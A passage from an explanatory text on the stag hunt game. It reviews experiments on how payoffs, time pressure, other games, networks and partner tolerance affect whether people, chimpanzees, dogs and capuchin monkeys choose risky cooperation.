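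Risk dominance predicts the majority's choice in most, but not all, of these games. In one game, hunting hare beside a stag hunter earned 45 points and hunting stag alone earned 20. Stag was risk-dominant, yet only 40 per cent of students chose it. In another, the same outcomes earned 85 and 40 points. Hare was strongly risk-dominant, yet half of the students hunted stag. A likely reason is that students who hunted stag alone lost only 20 points in the second game, compared with 40 in the first. Across all 16 games, a change in the loss from hunting stag alone affected choices almost twice as much as an equal change in the loss from deserting a stag hunter. Risk dominance, which compares the critical share with one half, gives the two losses equal weight.

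When the critical share was below one half, so that stag was risk-dominant, stag hunting rose steeply as the share fell further, but when it was above one half and hare was risk-dominant, changes in the share had little effect.

The payoffs alone did not determine what a group would do. In the game in the bottom right corner of the table, one session reached more than 90 per cent stag while another fell below 20 per cent, even though the students in both sessions came from the same university and had the same instructions.

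Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether people give up stag because they dislike risk. They gave another 70 students points that were percentage chances of winning $35, so a student with 60 points had a 60 per cent chance of the prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should try to get as many points as possible on average, whether or not they dislike risk. By the last round, these students' choices did not differ significantly from the other students' in any of the 16 games.

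The other games on the screen had a larger effect. Two further groups, of 66 and 68 students, each played only one game throughout, and hunted stag more often than students who played the same game among 16. One of these games had a critical share of 62 per cent, so hare was risk-dominant. The rate of stag hunting in it fell to 20 per cent when it was one of 16 games, but rose to a high level when it was the only game students played.

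Students who play 16 games together seem to carry expectations from one game to another. In the first round, they hunted stag more often in a game if the games next to it on the screen were more favourable to stag. The estimated effect was no smaller in the last round, but it was no longer statistically significant. Dal Bó and colleagues had first suspected that 16 games were too much to think about. That explanation is weaker because students behaved much the same in single games when three intermediate actions were added to make them more complicated.

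Some people may also be more willing than others to take the risk of cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who hunt stag are significantly more likely to cooperate in games that repeat indefinitely. This makes sense because repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which starting to cooperate is risky because the partner may not. Earlier research had found few personal characteristics that consistently predict who cooperates in such games. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that stag hunters are less affected by uncertainty about what other people will do. A correlation can't show whether this is a lasting trait or an expectation that people have in both games.

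### Less time to think

Bounded rationality includes limits on how long people can think before they choose. *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* (Belloc, Bilancini and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of a time limit on 185 students in Rome. The students played four games once each, always with a different partner, and learned the results only at the end. The critical share was 75 per cent in two of the games, as in the hare-3 game, and 62.5 and 87.5 per cent in the other two. About half of the students had ten seconds for each decision, and the rest had no time limit.

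| | Ten-second limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 88 | 97 |
| Average time per decision | 8.6 seconds | 16.7 seconds |
| Chose stag | 63% | 52% |

The time limit raised the rate of stag hunting by about 10 percentage points. This figure excludes 29 decisions that came too late, but Belloc and colleagues checked that excluding them did not produce the result.

Belloc and colleagues interpret this result through the *social heuristics hypothesis*, the idea that people in a hurry fall back on behaviour that usually works in daily life. If everyday stag hunts mostly end in cooperation, hurried people will hunt stag, while those with more time will consider the particular game. The researchers point out that the hypothesis alone doesn't predict more stag hunting. That prediction also requires an assumption about which habit people bring to the laboratory, and the experiment didn't measure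 that habit.

The payoffs still affected choices. Across both groups, the stag rate was about 27 percentage points higher in the easiest game than in the hardest. In their working paper, Belloc and colleagues also report that hurried players responded less to the payoffs, and that less experienced participants largely accounted for the results. This supports the view that the time limit led people to rely more on a general habit and less on calculation.

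Acting on habit didn't necessarily earn the hurried players more. If about 63 per cent of them hunted stag in the games with a critical share of 75 per cent, those who did would have earned more on average by hunting hare.

Belloc and colleagues also found that students who said they liked taking risks hunted stag somewhat more often. This seems to conflict with the lottery experiment at Brown, where removing the effect of risk attitudes made no difference. The two studies may measure different things. Someone who dislikes depending on a stranger might describe himself as cautious, and he still has to depend on the stranger when he is paid in lottery chances.

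### Best responses, mistakes and neighbours

These experiments mostly show what people choose, but several decision rules could lead to the same choices. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax looked at the rules more directly in *A Behavioral Study of "Noise" in Coordination Games* (2016). In their experiment, people played coordination games on networks, and 96 per cent of their decisions were the best response to what their neighbours had just done.

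The other 4 per cent of choices departed from the best response. People were less likely to depart from it when doing so would have lowered their payoff more, as in logit dynamics and in van Damme and Weibull's model of effort and care. But departures also varied with players' past payoffs in ways that suggested trial and error, so there is some support for viewing mistakes both as slips and as experiments. Mäs and Nax found little sign that departures clustered in time or among neighbours, which fits the usual assumption that players err independently. However, some people departed more often than others.

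An error rate of a few per cent is also far above the vanishing rates assumed in the theory of stochastic stability, and closer to the range in which Kreindler and Young found that selection can be fast. But their threshold applies to mistakes at the equilibrium the population is about to leave, so we can't tell from an average over all decisions whether a particular group would pass it.

In a minimum-effort game, best responders and imitators can act differently after seeing the same result. If one member of a group at effort 7 drops to 6, a best responder who thinks this was a single slip should stay at 7, while an imitator who copies the highest earner should drop to 6. In Weber's model, people move part of the way towards the previous minimum, with some random variation. This explains why effort falls without assuming that players compare themselves with the highest earner.

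Network experiments don't consistently show that local interaction helps. In the earlier experiment with three-player games on a circle, players tended towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. In *Coordination and Cooperation in Local, Random and Small World Networks* (2007), Alessandra Cassar instead found that players tended towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium on all three kinds of network. The tendency was strongest on *small-world networks*, where most links are local but a few connect distant players. A player's neighbours there were often each other's neighbours, and the long links kept all players within a few steps of one another.

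The two experiments used different games, so we can't tell from them whether the shape of the network caused the different outcomes. They do show that putting people on a network doesn't by itself lead them to the risk-dominant equilibrium. If people nearly always choose the best response to their neighbours, as Mäs and Nax found, the initial choices will matter a great deal. Many people start with stag even when it is risky, whereas contagion models usually start with everyone playing the same action.

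### Chimpanzees and dogs

Some other animals can also choose between working together for better food and working alone for worse food. *Pet dogs prefer to work alone* (Wallner Werneck Mendes, Cimarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained chimpanzees both to forage alone and to pull a rope with a partner. When pairs of chimpanzees then chose between the two, they coordinated on the joint task in 91 per cent of cases. In a follow-up with a more valuable solitary reward (the hare), they were less willing to leave it for the joint task, so they respond to the hare's value much as people do.

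Katerina Petrova (2026) reports in the Russian science magazine *N + 1* that chimpanzees preferred to work alone when working together gave the same reward, and switched to working together when that gave a larger reward. So they don't seem to cooperate just because they enjoy it.

Another experiment compared species by letting them exchange tokens for rewards. Humans reached the better outcome more often than chimpanzees, and chimpanzees more often than capuchin monkeys. Some humans and some chimpanzees appeared to reach it by predicting what their partner would do. The capuchins and the other chimpanzees seemed to match choices they could see, which works only if one partner moves first.

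Dogs did much worse. Wallner Werneck Mendes and colleagues tested 23 pairs of pet dogs, each from the same household, in six sessions of 30 trials. Either dog could get food alone from its own table. Better food lay on a shared table, which moved only if one dog pulled a rope and the other pulled a drawer at the same time and with similar force. The pairs coordinated on the shared table in only 5 per cent of trials. Dogs in a second group of pairs could get the better food alone, but did so just as rarely.

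This result is weak evidence of how dogs respond to the risk of hunting stag alone. The dogs had practised their own action on a different apparatus, but they had to discover by trial and error that the shared table needed both of them. In the group where cooperation paid more, the dogs were more inclined to cooperate in the first session, but they soon gave up. A dog that fails at the shared table a few times cannot know that better timing would have brought it the food. The simulated robots that Bernard and colleagues evolved had similar trouble acquiring the skill of hunting together.

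### Capuchins in an open group

Most animal experiments use pairs chosen by the researchers, so a pair may fail only because the two animals don't get along. *Cooperation in brown capuchin monkeys* (Baruah, Call and Seed, 2026) let monkeys in two groups at Edinburgh Zoo, one of 22 and one of 18, choose their own partners. For six one-hour sessions, each group had four boxes that a single monkey could open for ordinary food such as peanuts and maize. A fifth box held grapes, apple and raisins with peanut butter, but two monkeys had to press levers at opposite ends at the same time to reach them.

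| | East group | West group |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 22, including four juveniles and two infants | 18, all adults |
| Bouts of cooperation | 306 | 54 |
| Monkeys that cooperated at least once | 14 | 13 |
| Most bouts by one monkey | 143 | 27 |

Before this test, Baruah and colleagues had measured how readily each pair of monkeys fed close together. In both groups, this *tolerance* predicted which pairs would cooperate. The time a pair spent near each other in daily life did not significantly predict cooperation. A monkey may therefore work with one it rarely spends time near, as long as neither drives the other away from the food.

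Monkeys that were more curious also took part more often. The researchers scored each monkey's curiosity by how quickly it approached new boxes. Each one-point rise in this score was associated with 41 per cent more bouts of cooperation in the East group and 37 per cent more in the West group. Temperament may not be the only cause. Monkeys that approached early had more practice with levers, and others may have stayed back because a higher-ranking animal was in the way.

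Juveniles in the East group took part in more bouts than adult females, even after the analysis controlled for curiosity. Pairs with at least one juvenile were also the most likely to succeed. Adults may tolerate juveniles more easily, or juveniles may be more willing to keep trying. Age might help explain the difference between the groups, since the West group had no juveniles. But the West group's hierarchy was also changing, and two groups are too few to separate these explanations.

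Tolerance has also helped chimpanzees. The Max Planck Society's *Chimpanzees are better at solving resource dilemmas in larger, more tolerant groups* (2026) reports that groups with little aggression were best at preserving a shared resource, and that groups of four preserved it longer than pairs. This does not necessarily contradict the minimum-effort results, in which larger groups do worse, because the chimpanzees had to restrain themselves from using up the resource, whereas players in a minimum-effort game must all make an effort at once.

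The capuchins in the East group seemed to notice whether they had a partner. When another monkey was there, they pressed the lever of the shared box about 40 per cent more often and the levers of the single boxes less often. The West group showed no such difference overall, although as the sessions went on, its monkeys increasingly pressed the shared lever when a partner was there. Baruah and colleagues caution that the monkeys could have learned which situations bring food without understanding what the partner does.

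The researchers also say they did not design the study to test how payoffs affect the choice to cooperate. Unlike a lone stag hunter, a capuchin that found no partner at the shared box could walk to another box and eat there, so it lost only some time. We can't calculate a critical share from these rewards, and the counts of 306 and 54 aren't rates of choosing stag.

The animals could also see each other, as could the 45 pairs of people in the mouse experiment. Even in the dog experiment, the second dog started two seconds after the first and could have seen where the first went. An animal that finds a partner already at the other lever takes no risk by joining in. Only the first to arrive has to rely on a partner, and it can leave if none comes.
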